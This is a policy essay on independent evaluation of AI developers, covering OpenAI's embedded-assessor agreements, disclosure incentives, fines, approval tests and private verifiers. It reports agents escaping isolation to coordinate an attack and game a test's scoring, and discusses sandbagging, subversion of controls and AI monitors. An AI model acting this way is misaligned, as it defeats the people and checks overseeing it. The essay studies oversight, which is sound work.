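The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can learn a lot from internal records, though time limits how much. The three-person team included a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The team found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The team could not have learned this from the damage at Hugging Face alone.

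The investigators first had only two days on site, and two more invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones. Three people reading for eight hours a day over those six days would have had about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

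This affects some findings more than others. A computer can count messages reliably, but working out why the agents attacked requires interpreting what they wrote, which people had little time to check. More days on site would have helped with that, but would not have solved another problem Greenblatt described, which is that researchers lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing together.

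### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to control the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the same access as its employees. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge, as thezvi recounts.

A company's accountants and its safety researchers can see very different things, so an employee's access and "employee-like" access are both imprecise standards. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposed a more exact standard, under which evaluators would be able to use the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. The only exceptions would protect data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

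Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They wanted evaluators to cover at least three subjects: how developers monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend (alignment).

OpenAI then published its own plans for outside assessment, with four areas to examine and seven principles for assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay makes sense for a fault that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. But it also lets a developer announce the fault and the repair together, and without a fixed limit, a developer could use it to postpone bad news until after a release.

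Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not affect decisions. In October METR described the access it would ideally have. According to Mother Jones, this was the level of access given to an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

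### The four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading developers had signed in September. California sued OpenAI on the same day as the announcement, but the suit can't have prompted all four agreements, because Transluce had announced its own on 13 November.

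The table summarises the terms, with dashes where they are unclear.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | What happens inside models during training |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | – | – |
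| Access | Relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | Internal models and systems |
| Payment | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | None, under METR's general policy | – |
| Interviews | Employees authorised by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | None mentioned in its announcement | – | – |
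| Redaction | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Escalation | – | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | – | – |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, covering released models only | Findings, after redaction | Findings as the work proceeds |

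Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Thezvi lists the four claims they will test:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

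Specific claims give the evaluator something definite to confirm or refute and make it harder for the developer to reinterpret the question afterwards. But the team could miss a serious fault that none of the four claims covers.

METR has more freedom, but only within a single training run, where it can choose what to look for and adjust its experiments as it learns more. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. A second assessment would test whether OpenAI's own monitors can recognise misbehaviour, but its scope was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

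Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to find and fix faults during training. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

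### Findings about unreleased models

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff will see raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls what its report says, apart from redactions, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models.

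This restriction covers the models that the public has the fewest other ways to learn about, since customers and independent researchers can test released models but need the developer's permission to test internal ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's deception tests worked on released models but failed on a more capable internal one, its public report could describe only the success. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep details of unreleased products from competitors, but a narrower rule could protect those details while letting Transluce report the failure without naming the model or describing its abilities.

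The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements directly to the committee. The committee could therefore use its influence to act on a finding the public never sees, but outsiders would not know if it ignored a warning.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two planned a fuller assessment for early 2027 but had not settled the details, so Transluce will publish its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next stage. Transluce also hopes to examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae. This matters for safety because even good tests don't help if the company ignores the results.

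### The right to describe the limits

Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

A list of refused requests can be informative even when the withheld material stays secret. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 requests, 10 of which would reveal a fault. The developer refuses a fifth of all requests for good reasons, such as security, and 2 of these 20 refusals happen to hide a fault. The developer also refuses half of the other 8 requests that would reveal one. That makes 24 refusals, 6 of which hide a fault, so a reader who sees a request on the list should raise the estimated chance that it would reveal a fault from 10% to 25%. But three-quarters of the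 refusals hide no fault, so no single refusal proves that the developer is hiding something.

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because they are unfavourable. If it keeps that promise, only the 20 refusals made for good reasons remain in the example, and readers can't infer from a refusal whether there is a fault. But Apollo can't easily confirm that OpenAI is keeping the promise, because OpenAI may still withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Someone would have to see the withheld material to judge whether such a reason is genuine.

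Under a separate rule for interviews, Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Formal confirmation protects against misunderstandings and casual remarks, and makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But an employee's warning about something that left no written record will reach the public only if the company agrees to confirm it.

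### The agreements and the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets five conditions for credible embedding, and the agreements meet some of them.

| Condition | Where the agreements fit | Where they fall short or leave doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
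| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations with different specialities | Most of their questions differ, so they will seldom check one another |
| Transparency | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits; Transluce can go directly to a board committee | Broad redaction; no public results on internal-only models in Transluce's report |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce's funding doesn't depend on OpenAI | Transluce's published terms give no protection from lawsuits or loss of access |
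| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Internal models, training records and raw reasoning | Access limited to agreed subjects; restricted contact with staff |

The Forum's letter allows redaction only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also allows redaction of "other non-public information", which could include almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. If OpenAI rarely invokes this clause, it would still publish nearly as much as the Forum wants.

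Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI would have come closer to Altman's pledge by giving one team broad access than by giving four teams narrow access to different things. Four specialist teams can cover more subjects in depth, but they may all miss a fault that falls between their subjects.

The letter also names AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, and cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early examples of its use. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which should let readers compare the pilot with other evaluations and see which restrictions were unusual. Documented restrictions still apply, however, and neither the letter nor a voluntary standard can compel a developer to grant access.

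### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports criticisms from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Outside researchers need those conversations, she argued, because employees can point out what they have missed. She also noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. The article also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

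This restriction is a particular problem for employees who want to report wrongdoing. Someone who believes that managers have ignored a danger is unlikely to ask the company for approval before describing it. Apollo could still find the problem if the relevant records fall within its agreed subjects.

Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but its description of the restrictions largely matches what Apollo and Transluce have published. Thezvi was more positive about the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but still concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

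OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both sides may be right about what the assessors will see. The contents of a large training run are sensitive, and few outsiders have examined them. But deep access to a few areas is different from the general access that Altman promised. The lack of an agreed standard is a reason to start with a pilot, though OpenAI already had detailed examples to follow in the Forum's conditions and METR's October proposal.

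OpenAI dismissed three safety employees before it announced the agreements, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedding. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the pledge of "employee-like access" had been an overpromise that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back". In its public reply, OpenAI presents the programme as a first step, with more access to come.

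Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, so its report does not show that OpenAI fired anyone for supporting outside evaluation. Dismissed employees may judge a former employer harshly, but Korbak knew from the inside what the investigators had needed, so his view of the new terms deserves more weight than an ordinary critic's. Other employees may become more cautious with evaluators after seeing colleagues dismissed, whatever the reasons were.

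### Security and trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's case for limiting assessors' access to information. The forum, an association of leading developers, says that assessors should get only what they need for the task. It wants developers to protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights, and assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material securely before they receive it.

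These concerns are reasonable. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and detailed documents about those safeguards could help attackers get around them. Every additional person with access makes a leak slightly more likely. Evaluators who work with competing developers could also pass on a training method without meaning to. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

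The amount of access an evaluator needs also depends on the job. The forum distinguishes three uses of outside assessment:

- Confirming a developer's results, which may require its documents and enough model access to repeat a test.
- Testing a safety claim by independent methods, which usually requires much more hands-on work with the model.
- Adding expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

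A specialist who checks whether a biology test is realistic has no obvious need to read employees' messages. Giving every evaluator the same access as a senior safety researcher would be wasteful and risky.

The principle of minimum access works less well when the evaluator is looking for faults nobody has anticipated, because the developer cannot decide what information is necessary without some idea of where the fault might be. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might reasonably have thought that an evaluator of its hacking tests needed only the scores and the transcripts of a few agents. Those transcripts would not have shown how many agents were working together, so the evaluator could have missed the message board that linked 1,200 of them.

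The forum also says that open-ended tests are most valuable on models that are about to be released or already in use, because faults in unfinished models may disappear before release. That is a good reason not to judge a product by an early checkpoint. But an unfinished model can cause harm while it still has those faults, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so it needs testing too.

Embedding evaluators within a developer can reduce the conflict between security and access. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators can see more under stronger security controls. In Transluce's pilot, staff will work at OpenAI's premises on devices OpenAI provides, so sensitive files need not leave the building. Security is then a weaker reason to restrict what evaluators see, but still a good reason to control what they take away.

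Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator's staff can remember what they read. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the programme's rules. Such rules can limit who later works for a competitor without hiding anything from the evaluator during the assessment.

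## Rules that make honest reporting the developer's best choice

A developer that controls access can refuse an awkward request. OpenAI's agreements let some evaluators tell the public about a refusal, but OpenAI still loses little by refusing. Economists and AI researchers have proposed rules that would make hiding a bad result, or submitting a bad product for approval, less profitable than honesty. Each rule depends on quantities that a regulator or evaluator may struggle to determine.

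### Marking down refused access

An assessor has to decide how to score a developer that won't share its evidence. A Redwood Research researcher who writes as Buck describes a problem with each option in notes on the forum LessWrong. If the assessor makes a best guess, a developer doing worse than that guess benefits from hiding its evidence. If the assessor gives a bad score for the refusal, the score no longer shows what the assessor believes about the developer's safety.

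Let *q* be the score a developer would get if it shared everything, *k* the cost of sharing, measured in points, and *d* the score for refusing. The developer shares its evidence if

*q − k ≥ d*

Suppose all values of *q* from 0 to 100 are equally likely and a developer loses 15 points by sharing. As in the earlier example of voluntary disclosure, developers below 30 then stay silent, and the assessor's best guess for them is 15. If the assessor instead gives every silent developer 0, only those below 15 stay silent. This harsher rule halves the number of refusals, but the developers that still refuse have an average *q* of 7.5, so their published scores of 0 are too low on average.

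The error can be much larger when a developer has a good reason to refuse. A company with excellent security might deserve a score of 80 but keep the details secret because they would help attackers. If it considers that risk as bad as losing 90 points, it will refuse under either rule, and the harsher rule will give it a zero.

AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers' safety practices, at first scored Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the site less credible or useful. He expects such objections to be most persuasive to employees and others with private information, who can see that a score is wrong. A developer can use the mistake to discredit the whole assessment.

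An assessor could publish its best estimate of a model's safety and a separate grade for the developer's openness, but readers would still have to decide which to act on. If customers choose by the estimate, a developer faces no penalty for refusing access. If they choose by the openness grade, they may reject the safer model.

Reducing what developers lose by sharing helps under either rule. For example, an assessor could examine private evidence and publish only a conclusion. If this cut the loss from 15 points to 5, developers would refuse to share only scores below 10 under the best-guess rule and below 5 under the harsher one. However, readers would have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

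The assessor also needs to be able to risk displeasing the developer. Buck writes that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers, but an evaluator that needs access to do its work has more to lose by publishing a zero. He doesn't choose between the two rules, though he thinks assessors should plausibly try to get people to accept ratings that assume the worst.

### Random checks and fines

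A regulator with legal powers can punish concealment directly. If hiding a bad result gains a developer *G*, the chance of getting caught is *p*, and the penalty is *F*, honesty pays when

*p × F ≥ G*

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a dangerous test result and releasing its model on time. To cancel out that expected gain, the penalty must be at least $500 million if the chance of detection is 10%, but only $100 million if the chance is 50%.

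California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a far lower limit. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

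Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying misleading information and refusing access for an official evaluation can both lead to a fine, so a developer can't avoid punishment just by keeping the evaluators out.

The table compares these limits with those in an earlier, stricter California bill that never became law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that bill's penalties as a share of the cost of computing. The example is a company with $20 billion in turnover and a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train.

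| Rule | Maximum fine in the example | Largest gain it deters at a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Earlier bill, first violation (10% of computing cost) | $100 million | $10 million |
| Earlier bill, later violation (30%) | $300 million | $30 million |
| EU AI Act (3% of turnover) | $600 million | $60 million |

In this example, only the EU fine would deter a developer from a concealment that gains it $50 million. To reach $500 million under SB 53, a prosecutor would have to prove 500 separate violations, each serious enough for the maximum penalty of $1 million. A single fine of that size would be smaller than the gain even if detection were certain.

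The EU limit can also be too low to deter a company from hiding a fault. It reaches $500 million only for companies with a turnover above about $16.7 billion. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the higher of the two limits is 3% of yearly turnover, so a 10% chance of detection deters only gains of up to 0.3%. If hiding a fault protected a product that brought in an extra 5% of turnover, the maximum fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

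Actual fines may also fall well below the maximum. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, give it a hearing, and consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission could prove only half the cases it detected, the required penalty in the first example would double to $1 billion.

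Raising the chance of detection is an alternative to larger fines, and employees can help. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 requires developers to tell staff who manage serious risks about their whistleblower rights, and entitles a whistleblower to monthly updates on the investigation. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a hidden result and employees had an independent 30% chance of reporting it, the combined chance of detection would be 37%. The penalty needed to deter hiding the result would then fall from $500 million to about $135 million.

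Other amendments to SB 53 made detection harder. According to the California Legislature, the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to cover only those that cause actual harm. They also exempted risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, and the state now receives confidential summaries instead.

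A company caught hiding a danger may lose customers or face lawsuits as well as fines, so *F* can be much larger than the legal maximum fine. But nobody knows *p* in advance, and the developer can lower it by keeping fewer records or not running a test. SB 53 exempts false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it may also help a company that says a model appears safe after doing little to find out.

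### Approval tests that deter bad products

A regulator that approves products before sale can try to set a test that only companies with good products find worth taking. Bates and others have worked out the conditions, using drug approval as their example. In Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, the company knows whether its drug works and the regulator does not. The company pays *C* for a trial and earns *R* if the regulator approves the drug. If an ineffective drug has a chance *α* of passing, submitting it earns *αR − C* on average. The company has no reason to submit it when

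*α ≤ C/R*

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) credits the original version of this bound to Tetenov (2016).

Suppose a safety test costs an AI developer $10 million and permission to release a model is worth $1 billion. To deter the developer from submitting an unsafe model, the test must give such a model at most a 1% chance of passing. If the chance were 5%, a common standard in statistics, submitting an unsafe model would bring an average profit of $40 million. If permission were worth only $100 million, a 5% chance of passing would mean an average loss of $5 million, so the developer would not submit the model.

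The value of an approval therefore affects how far the public can trust it. Bates and colleagues consider a market with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and a test that passes 5% of the ineffective drugs and 80% of the effective ones. If an approval is worth $100 million to a company, only companies with effective drugs apply. If it is worth $1 billion, every company applies, and 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

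They also applied the condition to simplified versions of three approval procedures at the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. The table shows the average profit from submitting a placebo.

| Procedure | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
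| One trial with a stricter standard | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, at least one successful | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The strictest procedure deters companies from seeking approval for placebos except at the very highest profits. The loosest one, which Bates and colleagues describe as looser than the agency's typical behaviour, fails to deter them when the profit is $10 billion. The table suggests that if an AI regulator set one fixed pass mark, it would be too easy for the most valuable models or needlessly strict for the least valuable ones.

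Approval can be partial. Bates and colleagues let the regulator cap a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence, which they measure with an e-value. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. The cap is the e-value multiplied by the cost of the test.

For example, a moderately good result might have an e-value of 20 and a very good one an e-value of 100. If the test costs $10 million, the developer could earn up to $200 million after the first result and $1 billion after the second. Suppose an unsafe model has a 2% chance of the moderately good result and a 0.5% chance of the very good one, and its developer earns nothing otherwise. The developer would earn at most $9 million on average, less than the test costs. A regulator could apply this by allowing a limited release on moderate evidence and a full release on strong evidence.

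Bates and colleagues prove that rules of this kind, and only these, give the regulator the best result in the worst case, when nearly all potential applicants have bad products. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how common bad products are, only what approval is worth, which a developer has reason to understate. A profit cap would set that value, but the FDA doesn't cap drug profits, and an AI regulator might find a cap hard to enforce.

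The rule is also difficult to apply to AI because tests often cost little compared with the value of a release. Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems costs about $20,000 to run. If a safety test cost that much and approval were worth $1 billion, the rule would allow an unsafe model at most a one-in-50,000 chance of passing. The regulator could restore the 1% limit by charging a $10 million fee, but this would also keep out small developers with safe models. If such a model had an 80% chance of passing and would earn $12 million if approved, its developer would expect to earn $9.6 million, less than the fee, and so would not apply.

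A drug trial's random assignment of patients also lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug would pass by luck. No similar calculation covers all the ways a model might be unsafe. In the theory, the company can influence the result only through its product's quality, but an AI developer can also train a model to do well on the test.

Finally, developers often don't know whether their own models are safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is unsafe, and the test passes 1% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. With $1 billion at stake, the developer expects to gain $395 million by applying, so the rule doesn't deter it, though the test would still reject 99% of unsafe models. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the theory to a company that is unsure about its product and learns as testing proceeds, while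 the regulator pays part of the cost.

A company's choice also depends on its attitude to risk. A cautious company would avoid a bet that loses money on average, but Bates and colleagues note that it might also avoid submitting a good product. A start-up about to run out of money might take the bet anyway, because approval could save the company, and investors would bear most of the loss if the bet failed.

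### An auction for exceeding the minimum

A pass mark gives a developer no reason to do better than the minimum. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a prize for models that exceed it. They call the scheme CIRCA, and it works as follows:

1. The regulator announces a safety threshold, a date for release and a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
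2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe, and submits the model.
3. The regulator rejects models below the threshold and clears the others for release.
4. It pairs the cleared models at random and gives a prize to the developer of the safer model in each pair.

A developer can't recover what it spent on safety if its model loses the comparison or fails to meet the threshold. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because losing bidders also pay.

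Write *p* for the cost of just meeting the threshold and *v* for what the prize is worth to a particular developer. *F(v)* is the share of competing developers that value the prize at less than *v*. Each developer knows this distribution but doesn't know its rivals' individual values. In equilibrium, it spends

*b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz*

The last two terms have a positive sum whenever the developer values the prize, so every participant spends more than the minimum. A developer that values the prize more gains more from each increase in its chance of winning, so it spends more. It stops when a further increase would cost as much as it would bring in.

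Suppose meeting the threshold costs $20 million, every developer takes part, and all prize values from $0 to $10 million are equally common. The formula then simplifies to *b* = 20 + *v*²/20, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the prize at $6 million spends $21.8 million, and one that values it at $10 million spends $25 million. On average, developers spend about $1.7 million above the threshold cost. The prizes are worth about $3.3 million per developer to those who win them, so developers keep about half of that value as profit.

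Bornstein and colleagues compared the auction with a plain threshold by calculating the outcomes for two assumed distributions of developers' values. The auction raised average spending by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. The researchers also ran 100,000 simulated contests to check that a developer earned less if it spent more or less than the amount given by the formula. These results confirm the model's arithmetic, but no real developers took part. The 20% is an increase in spending, and the gain in safety could be smaller if each further improvement costs more than the last.

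The calculations also assume that a developer competes whenever its total value from release and the prize exceeds *p*. By the paper's formula, some of these developers would lose money by entering, because they might not win the prize. The real competition could therefore differ from the simulated one.

The scheme assumes that more spending always produces a safer model. Bornstein and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using fairness between racial groups as the measure of safety. As they raised the minority share of the training data from 5% to 50%, the gap in error rates between groups fell steadily from about 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of data and one kind of fault, but it doesn't show that more spending reliably reduces the risk of deception or hacking in a large language model.

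The most serious weakness is measurement, because the theory assumes that the developer and regulator test the model on similar data and reach the same score. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of an honest evaluation to future work, and suggest enforcing truthfulness through audits and the threat of legal action. The auction would still need something like the checks and fines described above. If developers can raise the measured score without making the model safer, the prize gives them a reason to spend more on doing so.

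A prize for beating others also discourages cooperation. A developer that shares a new safety technique improves its rivals' models and lowers its own chance of winning. A fixed reward for reaching a higher threshold would avoid this, but the regulator would have to choose the threshold without learning from competition how safe developers can make their models.

Random pairing adds some unfairness, since the developer of the second-safest model may be paired with the developer of the safest one and win nothing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing several times or dividing the prize according to rank, so that the developer in the middle gets half the prize. If the regulator holds auctions repeatedly, developers may also enter unfinished models early, because losing the comparison carries no penalty.

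### When ability can be hidden but not faked

The rules so far apply to companies. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how to design rules for AI agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. They start from the fact that a capable agent can sandbag, or deliberately fail a test, but a less capable one can't pass a test that is beyond it.

The designer commits in advance to a rule that turns the agent's report, such as its test score, into rewards or permissions. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle from economics, under which any result the designer can achieve with a complicated scheme can also be achieved with one in which the agent reports honestly and then follows a recommendation. The rule must deter dishonesty and disobedience both separately and together, since an agent could hide its ability so that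 it is supervised less closely and then disobey.

The main example limits what an agent may do after a test. In a simplified version, an agent makes payments for a company, and the right payment is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100. The agent knows the right amount but wants to overspend by a fixed sum. The company's loss is the square of the error. The company can set a spending limit but can't see the right payment.

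If an agent wants to overspend by £40, the best limit is £60. The agent then spends the full £60 whenever the right payment is £20 or more, and those right payments average £60. A lower limit would make the payments at the limit too small on average, and a higher one would make them too large.

Now suppose the company doesn't know which of two equally likely agents it has. The table shows how the best limits change with the relationship between ability and overspending.

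| Case | Less capable agent (can pay up to £80) | More capable agent (can pay up to £100) | Best limits if the company knew the agent | Best limits using test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability comes with better aims | Overspends by £40 | Overspends by £10 | £60 and £90 | £60 and £90 |
| Ability comes with worse aims | Overspends by £10 | Overspends by £40 | £80 and £60 | About £71 for both |

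When the more capable agent has better aims, the test works perfectly. That agent has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing would lower its limit from £90 to £60, and the less capable agent can't pass. When the more capable agent has worse aims, the company would like to give it the lower limit, but the agent could then fail on purpose and get the higher limit of £80. The test is useless in this case because the company does best by giving both agents the same limit.

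A limit based on test scores encourages honest reporting only if it never falls as measured ability rises. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a mixed case in which agents of middling ability have the worst aims. The best rule then gives a range of agents the same limit and allows more freedom to those that prove very high ability. In practice, the designer would need to know how aims vary with ability, which is one of the main things evaluators want to find out.

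The designer's options also depend on what it can measure. If it can check the facts afterwards but can't observe the agent's actions, it can reward accurate predictions and so learn what the agent knows about the world, but not the agent's aims or abilities. If it can measure neither facts nor actions, no reward scheme helps.

The designer might also use a second AI system as a monitor. Suppose the monitor can see the size of the stronger agent's bias toward overspending, but has a bias of its own. Bergemann and colleagues construct a set of reward schedules from which the monitor must choose. An honest choice exactly cancels the agent's bias, while a dishonest one makes the agent take an extreme action in some situations, which hurts the monitor more than lying helps it. The designer needs to know only the largest bias the monitor could have.

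This produces the ideal result in theory, but the threat works only if the designer permits the extreme actions. If the monitor's bias were at most £10, the extreme payment in the example would have to be above £156, although the right payment is never more than £100. An honest mistake by the monitor could trigger the same payment. Few designers would want to allow an extreme action as a deterrent if it could cause irreversible harm.

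Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is static. The designer sets the rule once, although in practice the designer might change it after seeing how the agent behaves. Their theory also treats an agent as if it had stable preferences, which they argue can usefully describe consistent behaviour even if the system doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense.

The theory is about AI agents and applies to developers only by analogy. A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is, for example by testing it with poor prompts or too little computing time. The developer has a reason to do this if a high score on a dangerous ability brings stricter safeguards, much as the more capable agent has a reason to fail. But developers can fake ability in a way the theory rules out. A model trained on leaked test questions can pass a test of skills it lacks, so a regulator can't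 treat a high score as proof of even a minimum level of ability unless it knows the questions stayed secret.

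## Licensed private verifiers and legal audit duties

Fines, pass marks and prizes all need somebody who can judge a model, and governments employ few people who can. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments license private bodies to oversee AI developers and require every developer to hire one. American bills call such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO. According to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of the idea, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version modelled on bank supervision, and a nonprofit called Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

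### How a regulatory market works

The scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as the highest acceptable chance that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. Private verifiers apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must hire a licensed verifier but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the verifiers' results and revokes the licence of any that falls short.

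Legislators then don't have to write technical rules that will soon be out of date. Verifiers compete for clients, so they can gain business by inventing cheaper tests that are equally accurate, whereas a fixed list of required tests gives nobody a reason to develop better ones. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect steady demand to attract engineers, security researchers and auditors, so that developers employ a smaller share of the experts. Freedman runs Fathom, which backed California's bill.

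The threat of losing its licence also discourages a verifier from going easy on clients, but price competition weakens that threat by making the licence less valuable. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $4 million a year and its licence is worth ten times that, or $40 million. Going easy on clients would bring in another $1 million a year. If the government revokes the licence of any verifier it catches, leniency becomes unprofitable once the yearly chance of getting caught exceeds 2.5%. But price competition could cut the verifier's profit to $500,000 a year. The licence would then be worth only $5 million, and the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 20%.

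### Shopping for a lenient verifier

An AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would usually select and pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies showed the same weakness when the companies they rated could switch to a competing agency. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy insurance instead.

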